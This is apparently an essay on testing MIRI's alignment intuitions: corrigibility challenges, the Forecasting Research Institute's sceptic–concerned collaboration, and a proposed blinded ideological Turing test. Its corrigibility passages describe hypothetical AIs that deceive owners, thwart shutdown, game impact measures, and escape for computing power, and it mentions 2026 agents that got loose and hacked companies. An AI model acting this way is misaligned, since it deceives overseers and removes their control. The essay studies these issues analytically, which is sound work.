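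He then gave his own account of corrigibility. Suppose an AI breaks a valuable vase while cleaning a house. It can tell the owner, clean up and say nothing, make a weak attempt to hide the accident, or buy an identical vase and lie so well that the owner never finds out. The owner likes each option less than the one before. But the owner also rates the AI's work, and will give the perfect cover-up the best rating because nothing seems to have gone wrong. Honesty and perfect deception therefore both get high ratings, while the half-measures between them get low ones. Christiano saw the same pattern when people try to turn an AI off or look inside it, since small attempts to thwart them fail and look bad, but decisive ones succeed and look fine.

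Christiano concluded that the line between corrigible and incorrigible behaviour is real and that a system could learn it without a long list of rules. He did not claim to know how to keep an AI corrigible, and he doubted that the two methods he mentioned would work reliably. One reader asked whether the gap would still exist when an AI had many more ways to act than four options in a row. Christiano conceded that nobody could define a space of behaviours in which the two kinds are fully separate, since "otherwise we'd probably be done". He said a good argument against his view would have to show that the distinction is an illusion, and that pointing out the countless ways an AI could interfere with people does not show this.

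The comment would have scored close to zero in the table. Yet one reader said it gave a better intuition for why corrigibility might be natural than anything else they had read, so Christiano had conveyed at least part of an intuition in a page of text. The last of Yudkowsky's headings is closest to Christiano's idea, but Yudkowsky adds that none of his fictional researchers think it wise to build that principle into a system in a hurry. He prefers 15 separate precautions to one deep one that might fail.

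Another entrant admitted not knowing what Yudkowsky usually means by corrigibility and doubted that it was a single concept. It might be only a collection of unrelated properties that make a strong AI less likely to kill everyone when it first goes wrong. The entrant spent one to two hours thinking and up to another hour writing, and based the entry on "locality", meaning that the AI should avoid affecting, thinking about or optimising anything outside a small region of space and time. Whenever its principles conflict, the AI should stop and report an error.

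That guess describes Yudkowsky's text rather well. He lists 15 precautions with different purposes, then asks whether anyone could build an AI that understood corrigibility as "a compact general concept". So someone can write a respectable list of a concept's parts while unsure that the concept exists, and the list is poor evidence that its author understands whatever connects them.

Publishing Yudkowsky's list did not settle whether it was better. Udell (2022) reposted it on LessWrong that September in *Dath Ilan's Views on Stopgap Corrigibility*, where Thomas Kwa, a reader, quoted Christiano's prediction and thought it had proved correct. Kwa found the list less clearly fundamental than "AGI Ruin", and attributed most of the difference between it and the attempts by Kulveit and John Wentworth to taste.

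Kwa then talked to Yudkowsky and partly changed his mind. He now better understood the thinking that had generated the list, and said that it seemed "pretty good and non-arbitrary", though still with a large element of taste. Kwa is only one reader, and Yudkowsky had just explained the list to him, but Collins would expect him to learn something from a conversation that he had not learned from reading. Kwa later suggested that other readers write out in detail the failure that each principle prevents, estimate how likely it is, and add principles of their own. This exercise could reasonably serve as the homework that Yudkowsky had not worked out when he talked to Ngo.

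### Finding the flaws

In the comments on *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, readers were better at attacking one another's principles than at guessing Yudkowsky's. For example, Kulveit suggested an AI that wants to stop existing. A critic said that a weak version might do the task in exchange for being destroyed, but would be too weak to be useful. A strong one could blow itself up, or destroy everything so that nobody could ever rebuild it. Another commenter defended the idea by comparing the AI to a good teacher, who hopes that the pupils will stop needing him but does not abandon them on the first day. That describes the AI the designers want, so it doesn't answer the critic's concern that they might get a different one.

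Another entrant suggested that an AI should prefer actions that it can undo. Asked to put a strawberry on the bottom plate of a stack, it should lift the other plates off carefully, because smashed plates are hard to restore. To avoid rewarding an AI that freezes the world, the entrant measured change against what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Readers quickly found two ways for this to go wrong. The AI could ignore the request until its frustrated owner placed the strawberry by hand, then count the job as done with no side effects. Or it could smash the plates to lower its long-run impact, reasoning that people will soon get rid of a clumsy robot but keep using a careful one, which will go on to put thousands more strawberries on plates.

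One long entry relied on safeguards outside the AI. Its writer wanted hardware that the AI could not alter, a device that blocks every message people have not approved, and three identical processors that cut the power if their outputs differ. He compared the AI to a contractor who submits a plan and does nothing until the client approves it. A critic answered that the AI, like the contractor, has to think unsupervised before it submits anything. To produce a really inventive plan, it has to want to produce a good one, and escaping would help because it could then get more books and computing power. So the dangerous behaviour may come before there is any plan for people to reject.

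This is close to the point about planners that Yudkowsky had struggled to get across to Ngo. The critics in this thread weren't speaking for MIRI, and they found such flaws within a day, apparently without much effort. The thread is fairly good evidence that some people outside MIRI could judge a proposal by MIRI's standards in 2022. They may have learned to do it from Yudkowsky's writings, in which case at least this part of the skill can be taught.

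### The challenger as judge

Yudkowsky asked people to do better than his tag "overall" but did not say what would count as better. The entries were not anonymous, and entrants could read earlier ones before posting. Someone linked to the finished text in the thread, with a warning for those still writing. One reader hoped that both Yudkowsky and Christiano would grade the entries, which would at least have shown whether they agreed on what made an entry good.

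Yudkowsky was also the obvious judge, and even an honest judge in his position would probably favour his own list. He had included the principles he thought most important, so an entry that left one out would look incomplete to him, and anything an entry added would look like a distraction. He said he hoped to be pleasantly surprised, but only entrants who shared his taste could have surprised him, and he could have read any other result as confirmation that nobody else had the ability. A blinded comparison, with the scoring rules fixed beforehand, would have been harder for either side to dismiss.

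In December 2022, MIRI gave readers a more definite task, challenging them to criticise the alignment research plan OpenAI had published that August before they saw MIRI's own criticism. OpenAI intended to train AI systems on people's feedback, then train them to help people check the work of other systems, and eventually have them do alignment research. This was a better test in one respect, because everybody had to respond to the same document, and objections to a particular plan are easier to compare than lists of principles.

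It was still hard to tell whether entrants understood MIRI's reasoning or were remembering its arguments. In "AGI Ruin", published six months earlier, Yudkowsky argues that people who propose to use AI only for some safe purpose nearly always make one of two mistakes. Either the work needs an AI powerful enough to be dangerous, or doing it will not stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI soon afterwards. A reader who applied this to OpenAI's plan would have had a good chance of producing MIRI's main objection, even if they could not have thought of it unaided. Entrants could have marked which points they had taken from MIRI, but people often forget where they first met an idea. The challenge also depended on MIRI publishing its own critique for comparison, preferably one finished before it read any entries.

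### Intuitions from failed attempts

In *Why Corrigibility is Hard, and Important*, Raemon (2025), who helps to run LessWrong, described a different explanation for MIRI's confidence. While discussing the online material that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Raemon paraphrased from memory a passage about MIRI's serious attempt to solve corrigibility. By this account, MIRI had brought in some very able people and had also consulted others who were sure that a corrigible mind would be easy to design, at least in a toy setting. MIRI's researchers were so sure that the problem was hard because of the "technical intuitions" they gained from this work.

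If Raemon remembered this correctly, MIRI was saying that its researchers had learned something from practice that they had not learned from talk. Ribeiro and Dreyfus would expect this, and Collins's early study of lasers makes it plausible. If so, the 2022 challenges tested the wrong thing. Kulveit could not have learned in 40 minutes what MIRI's researchers had learned from years of failed attempts, so even a perfect score would not have shown that he shared their confidence.

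MIRI's failure is weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. Suppose that a small team would always fail at a problem that is hopeless with present methods, and would fail four times out of five at one that is merely very hard. Its failure then raises the odds of the hopeless case by a factor of only 1.25, so somebody who thought the two equally likely should move from 50 per cent to about 56 per cent. MIRI's researchers would reply that they also know how the attempts failed, and that one proposal after another broke in the same way. That is better evidence, but much of it can be written down. For example, a single paragraph can explain how a lottery ticket defeats one scheme for a shutdown button.

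The experience has also not affected everyone the same way. Christiano came away disagreeing, and people who found MIRI's problems unpromising were presumably more likely to leave than those who found them fundamental. The reactions of the people MIRI talked to about toy settings would be more informative, because they began as doubters. If most of them tried to specify a corrigible mind, failed, and became as pessimistic as MIRI's researchers, MIRI would have a strong case that working on the problem teaches something. If they failed and were still optimistic, MIRI's confidence probably has more to do with who joined it and stayed.

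In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, Raemon also suggested what he would have written in the book. He would have acknowledged that MIRI's level of confidence is "pretty weird", that it rests partly on intuitions from its own research, and that readers may reasonably not believe it. He would then have told them that they do not need to be so confident, because even a much weaker belief that alignment is difficult makes building a superintelligence now extremely reckless.

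## Sceptics and worried experts in a forecasting collaboration

Some people reject even the weaker belief in the danger that Raemon thought was enough. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, paid 22 people, some worried about the danger and others sceptical, to work out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) found that the two sides could list each other's arguments fairly well but hardly changed their forecasts.

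The project grew out of a tournament that the institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, was 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not fully considered the arguments for worrying, and others suspected that the experts talked too much to people who agreed with them.

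For the new project the institute invited eleven sceptics who had put extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine of them were superforecasters. The institute also invited eleven "concerned" participants whom it expected to give more than 10 per cent. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. The concerned group's first forecasts ran from 4 to 65 per cent, and most were much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, so the group was not a sample of MIRI's camp.

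The choice of participants made agreement unlikely, because the sceptics had already spent months in a tournament with more worried people and their risk estimates had stayed below 1 per cent.

### Eighty hours and thirty-one

The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, who also worked out the joint summary with Soares. They could also question AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency in three sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls, and the rest of the discussion took place on a private forum.

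All participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse so deep that, for a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy produced less than a trillion dollars a year. A future in which AIs permanently rule over billions of living people would not count. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the definition misleading. He or she roughly shared the concerned group's expectations, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

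The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three credited the reaction of governments and the public to AI after the recent release of GPT-4. One had a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, one now thought that an AI might take over without causing a catastrophe of the defined kind, and one gave no reason. So at least half of the movement towards the sceptics came from the news rather than from anything the sceptics said. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts for substantive reasons, one corrected a typing error and four lowered theirs. Their mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent, although their median rose.

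Scientists who collaborate with their opponents also tend to give unclear answers about whether anybody changed their mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. The scientists could usually run a study together and look at the result, whereas the forecasters disagreed about an event that might be decades away.

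### Measuring a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind. The participants and moderators thought of about 250 candidates. Participants then gave quick ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. For each question a participant estimated the chance of a "yes", and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers worked out the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no, because the two cases have to average out to the participant's original forecast. Someone who puts catastrophe at 20 per cent, a yes at 35 per cent, and catastrophe after a yes at 28 per cent must put it at 15.7 per cent after a no:

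0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

A question's "value of information" is the average amount its answer would change a participant's forecast, with each possible answer weighted by how likely the participant thinks it is. A question about a shocking event therefore scores low if the participant thinks the event almost certainly won't happen. The researchers measured changes on a logarithmic scale, because a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than a move from 15 to 18 per cent.

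This limits how much a sceptic can expect to learn. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance cannot consistently think there is more than a one-in-ten chance that they will later raise that to 1 per cent, because a one-in-ten chance already adds 0.1 per cent to their expected later estimate, which must equal their current one.

The second measure, "value of discrimination", is how much closer two people would be, on average, once they knew the answer. The strongest question by this measure was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude before 2030 that the best models could devise ways to copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. The study illustrates the measure with a sceptic whom it calls Blake, who began at 0.2 per cent, and a concerned participant it calls Yael, who began at 22.9 per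 cent. If METR reached this conclusion, they would be about 30 points apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If it did not, they would be about 19 points apart. They gave the event a 15 and a 31.5 per cent chance respectively, which the researchers combined into 22 per cent. The average gap is then:

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

The sceptics and the worried experts started 22.7 points apart, and the best question in the study would bring them about one point closer. On the logarithmic scale, it would remove 5.35 per cent of their disagreement.

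The table gives each group's median forecasts for some of the leading questions. Before considering any of the events in these questions, the median concerned participant put the probability of catastrophe at 25 per cent and the median sceptic put it at 0.1 per cent.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | Catastrophe if it does: concerned | Catastrophe if it does: sceptics |
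|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Computing needed for the best result in a major AI field falls a hundredfold in a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.3% |
| Major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
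| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree that alignment has a solution in theory | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their forecasts of catastrophe | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |

These forecasts are not very reliable. One question was about the chance of a later catastrophe if there were first two disasters in which AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned participants' median answer was 37 per cent in ten-minute forecasts. When they spent an hour on the question, it was 17 per cent, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 per cent. Some thought such disasters would show that AI was out of control, while others presumably expected them to frighten governments into acting.

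### What the incidents of 2026 change

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien describe agents that got loose inside OpenAI in 2026 and hacked other companies. This is relevant to the question about copying and shutdown, which requires an evaluator to conclude that the best models can gather resources, copy themselves and survive a determined attempt to switch them off. Hacking is one way to gather resources, but it does not show that the agents had the other two abilities. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post, a reader pointed out that one of the detailed criteria was much harder than the others, because a leading model that runs on specialised hardware would need a team of human engineers to meet it.

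The incident is closer to what the power-seeking question describes. Qualifying behaviour includes hacking on the AI's own initiative and taking steps to get round its developers' attempts to restrain it. A "yes" would also require that the system cost at least $10 million to develop and that its developers tried to disable or destroy it in response. The median sceptic expected a "yes" to raise their estimate only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

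A "yes" on copying and shutdown would also leave most of the disagreement in place. The median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1 per cent and the median concerned participant's would stay at 25, so the gap would shrink from 24.9 points to 24. Some concerned participants would be more worried by such a finding because dangerous AI had arrived sooner, and others less worried because somebody had tested for it and caught it. A sceptic whom the study calls James gave three reasons for staying calm: the AI might barely have the abilities, it might not want to harm anyone, and people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards.

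Participants did not always do what they expected. Concerned forecasters mostly said that particular policies would not change their forecasts much, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because politicians had begun to pay attention. An actual attack by AI agents might likewise move a sceptic more than an imagined one. To find out, the Forecasting Research Institute would have to ask its participants again. Outsiders cannot follow their later opinions, because *adversarial-collab*, the institute's public file of the forecasts, also identifies participants only by aliases.

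### Listing the other side's arguments

At the end of the project, each participant listed the three best arguments from each side. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers and compared each side's account of its own arguments with the other side's account of them. They concluded that each group could summarise the other's arguments "in a way that mostly matched".

The lists mostly match. The sceptics' arguments fall into six groups: many things would have to go wrong quickly, killing everybody is hard, theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples, there is little evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people, people will probably solve the control problem, and 2100 is too soon. The concerned group's version includes the first three and something close to the fifth. It has no direct equivalent of the fourth and sixth, about what AI would want and how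 soon it would be dangerous, though a few individuals touched on both. In their later analysis, Rosenberg and colleagues named goals and timing as themes underlying the whole disagreement.

The sceptics' version of the concerned group's case matched the group's own on five of six points: that past frequencies are a poor guide, that progress is fast, that alignment is hard, that competition makes developers careless, and that most AIs would seek things such as resources and survival whatever their goals (which safety researchers call instrumental convergence). The sceptics left out the argument that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. They added one that the concerned group seldom gave, that people should prepare for very dangerous possibilities even if they are unlikely.

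The researchers asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group in general, but not whether they accepted that group's version of their view. Seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some participants commented that the other group was misunderstanding their arguments. The researchers judged the match themselves, which is a weaker check than the one Soares gave Dewey or Christiano gave Wentworth. A participant could also have copied a good list from the forum without being able to answer a new question from the other side's point of view.

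Rosenberg and colleagues report in their executive summary that they found "moderate evidence" against the idea that poor understanding or too little engagement caused the disagreement, but in their conclusion they call the evidence strong. "Moderate" is more accurate, and they also acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to achieve.

### Forecasting the other side's opinions

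A numerical prediction of another group's opinions is harder to fake than a list of its arguments, because the prediction can be proved wrong. Two questions in the study asked for such predictions. The sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, gave a 5 per cent chance that the median superforecaster in the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 per cent or more by 2030. The concerned group gave it 30 per cent. The other question asked whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda) would say by 2030 that their forecast of catastrophe had halved. The concerned group gave this a 20 per cent chance and the sceptics 3 per cent.

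The sceptics expected almost nobody to change their mind, including people they thought were badly wrong. Perhaps they thought the evidence would not become clear within seven years, or that alignment researchers would not respond to it. The concerned group thought change was more likely on both sides. Both predictions can be scored in 2030, although a single outcome will be weak evidence of how accurate forecasts as low as 3 and 20 per cent were.

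Forecasts about opinions are easy to misread as forecasts about the world. For a later panel of experts, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute at first presented as the chance of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the institute corrected the wording after a reader objected. Someone who is sure that 23 of every 100 members will choose the rapid scenario gives the same answer as someone who thinks there is a 23 per cent chance that all of them will and otherwise none will.

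In the 2022 tournament, the median expert expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal mark in July 2025, which settled Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a second-hand account, describes a September 2025 follow-up that found both groups had greatly underestimated progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent chance to test results that AI then achieved.

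These errors should reduce confidence in the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon. They are weaker evidence about who is right on catastrophe, because both groups in the 2023 project already thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90 per cent and the concerned group at 88 per cent.

### The same danger, spread over centuries

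The groups disagreed much more about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them said never. The sceptics expected that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that governments or costs would keep some powerful systems out of use.

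The two groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human well-being. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance of such an outcome in the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. They differed more on timing, with the concerned group giving a 35 per cent chance before 2100 and the sceptics 7.6 per cent. For the years from 2200 to 3023, the sceptics gave 20 per cent and the concerned group only 1 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called this result one of the most thought-provoking, since even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. Several sceptics called their own low forecasts alarming. One wrote that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of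 humanity deserved the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance.

The bad outcomes counted in the thousand-year figures include human misuse of AI and low well-being as well as extinction, so the figures do not show that the groups nearly agreed. The worried experts' median estimate of the chance that an AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.02 per cent.

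### Default success and default failure

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: poor engagement or understanding, different expectations up to 2030, different expectations after 2030, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI. They did not list intuition separately, but the last explanation is closest to it.

A concerned participant called Teshi described the difference in worldview well. Sceptics ask what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiply the chances of each step. Teshi called this "default-success" reasoning. Concerned people ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive, and multiply those. Suppose that each list has five independent steps and each step has an even chance:

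0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

The sceptic multiplies the probabilities of a list of steps to extinction and gets 3 per cent, while the concerned person gets 3 per cent for survival by the same method. Multiplying does not show which list is the right starting point, and the steps are seldom independent. The choice of list depends on what each person expects by default. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large animals after humans reached their continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

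The two groups also trusted different authorities, and still did after two months of discussion. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds, and for the concerned group it was whether alignment researchers would. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their forecasts at all if the researchers halved theirs. A sceptic the study calls Gus said that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, and that his response would depend on why they had changed their minds.

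In its summary, the institute asks how much of the disagreement comes from explicit arguments, from "difficult-to-articulate worldviews", or from motives unrelated to evidence, but the study cannot separate these. Teshi described the differences in a few sentences, yet stating them did not resolve them. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that his critics lack an intuition, but it fits equally well with the concerned group lacking one, such as an experienced forecaster's sense of how rarely dramatic predictions come true. Superforecasters do have a record of accurate forecasts, although most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions that resolve within two years.

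### Does knowing the concepts cause concern?

A survey of AI experts seems to support the simpler explanation that sceptics have not learned the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people and got answers from 111. Two thirds of respondents were academic researchers, 16 per cent worked in industry, and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. They rated how well they knew four safety concepts, including the alignment problem and instrumental convergence, and four ordinary machine learning concepts. They also rated how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

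Field found two clusters of opinion. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think the danger was overstated and that people could always switch a system off. Others saw future AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about AI safety concepts, and the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with them. Still, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

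More of Field's respondents knew about instrumental convergence than the abstract suggests. The abstract gives the share who had heard of it as only 21 per cent, but in the detailed results 63 per cent chose one of the two lowest categories, "never heard of it" and "heard of it". So at least 37 per cent knew a little about it or more, and the 21 per cent seems to be the share who knew it well or fairly well.

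The correlation could easily arise because people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about alignment, and some of them take jobs in it, so it does not show that learning the concepts makes people worried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which presumably attracts people who think the work is urgent. Ten of them could produce much of the correlation. Suppose that ten safety researchers score 4 out of 4 for familiarity and 5 out of 5 for concern, while the other 100 people average 1 and 3, with a standard deviation of 1 on each scale and no connection between knowledge and worry. The correlation in the whole sample would still be about 0.35, which is above the 0.25 that Field used as the threshold for drawing a link between two beliefs.

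The low response rate could have strengthened the correlation between familiarity with AI safety research and concern, if people who know the field and dislike it ignored the email. The same survey found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine learning concepts. Neither correlation proves that ignorance, whether of safety research or of machine learning, makes people complacent or afraid.

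Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings and asked about the nine statements before and after. Three of the readings warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that left out existential risk. Random assignment is the right way to test whether a reading changes answers, but even a large shift would show only what one persuasive passage does in a few minutes, and Field did not randomise who already knew the concepts.

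The institute's sceptics are a better test of whether learning the arguments is enough to change people's forecasts. They read the concerned group's material, questioned its experts, and named instrumental convergence among its best arguments. One of them, Blake, wrote on the concerned group's behalf that the sceptics had given no convincing reason to dismiss it. After a median of 80 hours, the sceptics' median forecast had risen by 0.02 percentage points. They were eleven people chosen partly for their doubts, so an ordinary machine learning researcher new to the arguments might well respond more.

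## How a blinded test between two alignment camps could be run

In the forecasting project, everybody knew which side the others were on, and the researchers decided whether each group had described the other correctly. A blinded test would hide the writers' identities and let the people being imitated judge the imitations. Nobody seems to have run one between alignment camps. In June 2026, LessWrong's list of posts on ideological Turing tests had no title that described one. The closest were a 2024 guess at the vision of Conjecture, a company that works on AI safety, and a 2025 post called "EA ITT: An attempt", where EA stands for effective altruism. Shapira also came close when he rehearsed as Robin Hanson, but he learned only by debating Hanson that the rehearsal "wasn't quite enough to fully anticipate the real Robin's answers", as he admits in *Robin Hanson AI X Risk Debate Highlights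 and Analysis*.

Laboratory researchers could pose as members of MIRI's camp while people from that camp judge them, and then the two sides could swap roles. As in the games with colour-blind players, the organisers would need to run both halves to interpret the result of either.

### Who counts as a member

Nobody has aligned a superhuman AI, so neither camp has a record of success that the other would accept as proof of expertise. This makes it harder to identify the real members for a test than it would be in gravitational-wave physics, where an organiser could look at who built the detectors and analysed the data.

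Organisers could ask people which camp they belong to, but the usual labels don't fit this disagreement. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* divides people by whether they want to race to superintelligence. Someone might oppose the race because they fear what a government would do with superintelligence, yet think engineers could control it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more opposition than its author expected to standard views, such as that the main threat is an AI takeover. People outside MIRI's camp disagree with it for many reasons, so a judge would have trouble saying what a typical one sounds like.

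A narrower question would separate the camps more clearly. Karnofsky and Soares traced their disagreement to whether training an AI to do really useful research would almost certainly produce a dangerous AI unless people took precautions. Organisers could ask every volunteer how probable they think this is, put those above 90 per cent in one camp and those below 50 in the other, and leave out the rest. But someone may answer 95 per cent only because they admire Yudkowsky. The organisers could therefore ask each volunteer to name people whose judgement on the question they trust, and accept only those named by several others on the same side.

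Letting a camp decide who belongs to it limits what a failed imitation can show. If MIRI's researchers decide who has the security mindset, a pretender who fails to convince them may lack a real skill or only a shared habit of thought. Physicists also decide who is a good physicist, but their instruments give outsiders some reason to trust the decision.

Organisers should settle the lists of members and judges before anyone starts writing. Otherwise a camp whose judges were fooled could say that those judges had never really understood the view. A camp could also decide, after an outsider had passed, that the questions had never required its mindset. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, describes critics of AI doing something similar, often deciding that a task never required intelligence once a machine could do it. Turing wanted interrogators who were not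 experts on machines, partly because people who can explain what a machine does are reluctant to call it intelligent. Organisers can't use ordinary judges as he did, because Collins's social scientists couldn't tell physicists from people who were guessing. They can instead ask both camps to sign a statement, before the test, of what each result would mean.

### Matching the writers and checking the judges

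Alignment is a small field, and its members know one another's opinions and prose. If the real member in a pair were Soares, many judges would recognise him and identify the pretender by elimination. The real members should therefore be people who have worked in the camp for years but published little. Organisers should pair each pretender with a real member of similar experience and public profile. Judges should say whether they recognise either writer before they choose, and organisers should exclude the judgements of those who do.

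The pair should also write about equally well, or judges may pick the worse writer instead of the worse imitation. All players could give their own answer to one question, an editor from outside the field could rate the answers for clarity, and organisers could then pair people with similar ratings. A fixed word limit would remove the clue that length may have given judges in the street-crossing experiment. Organisers could also correct spelling and cut links and personal stories under rules they publish beforehand. They should not let a language model rewrite the answers, because it might strengthen a weak argument.

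Real members can also distort the test. Kabbach (2025) argues in *Normality and the Turing Test* that the game makes human players behave as they think they should to seem normal. A MIRI researcher trying to be recognised might write a caricature of MIRI's views, more pessimistic about AI than what he would write to a colleague. Organisers could discourage this by paying real members a flat fee, asking them to write as if to a colleague, and paying a bonus only to pretenders who pass.

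The judges should come from the imitated camp, even though insiders can have stereotypes of their own side, as Libresco's readers did. Kabbach adds that such a test means little unless judges and players roughly agree on what is normal. To check the judges, the organisers could include some pretenders who ought to fail, such as computer science students who have spent a weekend reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and a few essays. If the judges can't catch the students, a laboratory researcher who fools them has proved very little.

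Organisers could also include a few pairs in which both writers are real members, after warning the judges that such pairs exist. If the judges are as confident about those pairs as about the others, their confidence should carry little weight. Similarly, in a sample protocol for testing AI systems from *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?*, the AI must be identified less often than judges mistake the humans for AIs in order to pass.

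The pretenders should include some who have only read MIRI's work and some who have spent years talking with its researchers. If both groups fail, and the judges can still recognise their colleagues, Yudkowsky's claim that the skill is hard to pass on looks stronger. If the group that talked with researchers does much better, Collins is probably right that people can learn a great deal from conversation.

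### One question for each ability

| Ability | Example question for someone posing as a MIRI researcher | How to score the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the view | Why would an AI trained to please its raters become dangerous once it is much smarter than they are? | Judges choose between two writers |
| Answering new questions | A laboratory reports that its newest model no longer deceives its trainers in any test. Are you more worried or less, and what would you ask first? | Judges choose between two writers, and may ask follow-up questions |
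| Judging work | Rank these six unpublished safety proposals, and describe the first way each would fail. | Organisers compare the ranking with the rankings that members made separately |
| Producing ideas | Take a week to repair one of the six proposals, or to describe a kind of failure that nobody has published. | Members rate the ideas without knowing who wrote them |

Most serious pretenders would probably get through the first question, since they can learn the answer from MIRI's essays. The second is harder because the report is invented, though a player could apply either camp's published arguments to it. Members of the imitated camp who aren't judging should write the questions and keep them secret until the session.

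The third question is based on Collins's observation, from marking other people's answers about gravitational waves, that recognising a right answer was "nearly as much of an indicator of understanding as providing the answer". To score the rankings, organisers need to know how closely real members agree with one another. If two members' rankings typically have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 means complete agreement, a pretender whose rankings also correlate at 0.5 with theirs has done as well as a real member. If the members' own rankings barely correlate, they have no shared standard for the pretender to learn, which would cast doubt on the claim that their intuition picks out bad proposals. One or two of the proposals should have a flaw that a mathematician can demonstrate, like the lottery ticket that defeats one shutdown button scheme, so that part of the score doesn't depend on the camp's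 opinion.

People get more time for the fourth question than they had in Yudkowsky's day-long challenge, and real members must answer it too, which gives the organisers the baseline that was missing in 2022. If MIRI's researchers count only one in five of their colleagues' ideas as progress, a pretender who gets one in five accepted is doing well. The organisers would learn very little from only one idea per player.

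### How many judgements are enough

The organisers also have to choose the pass mark before the test. A judge who guesses between two writers will be right half the time, so a panel has to do clearly better than that to show that it detected the pretender. If nine judges guess independently, there is a 9 per cent chance that at least seven will be right and a 2 per cent chance that at least eight will be. The usual standard accepts a result that luck would produce less than 5 per cent of the time, so at least eight of the nine judges have to be right.

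Suppose that a pretender is fairly easy to catch and that each judge has a 70 per cent chance of picking him out. The chance that at least eight of the nine do so is:

9 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3 + 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.20

The panel would therefore fail to detect him four times out of five. Even seven right answers out of nine would not count as a detection, though most people would guess from that score that the judges had noticed something.

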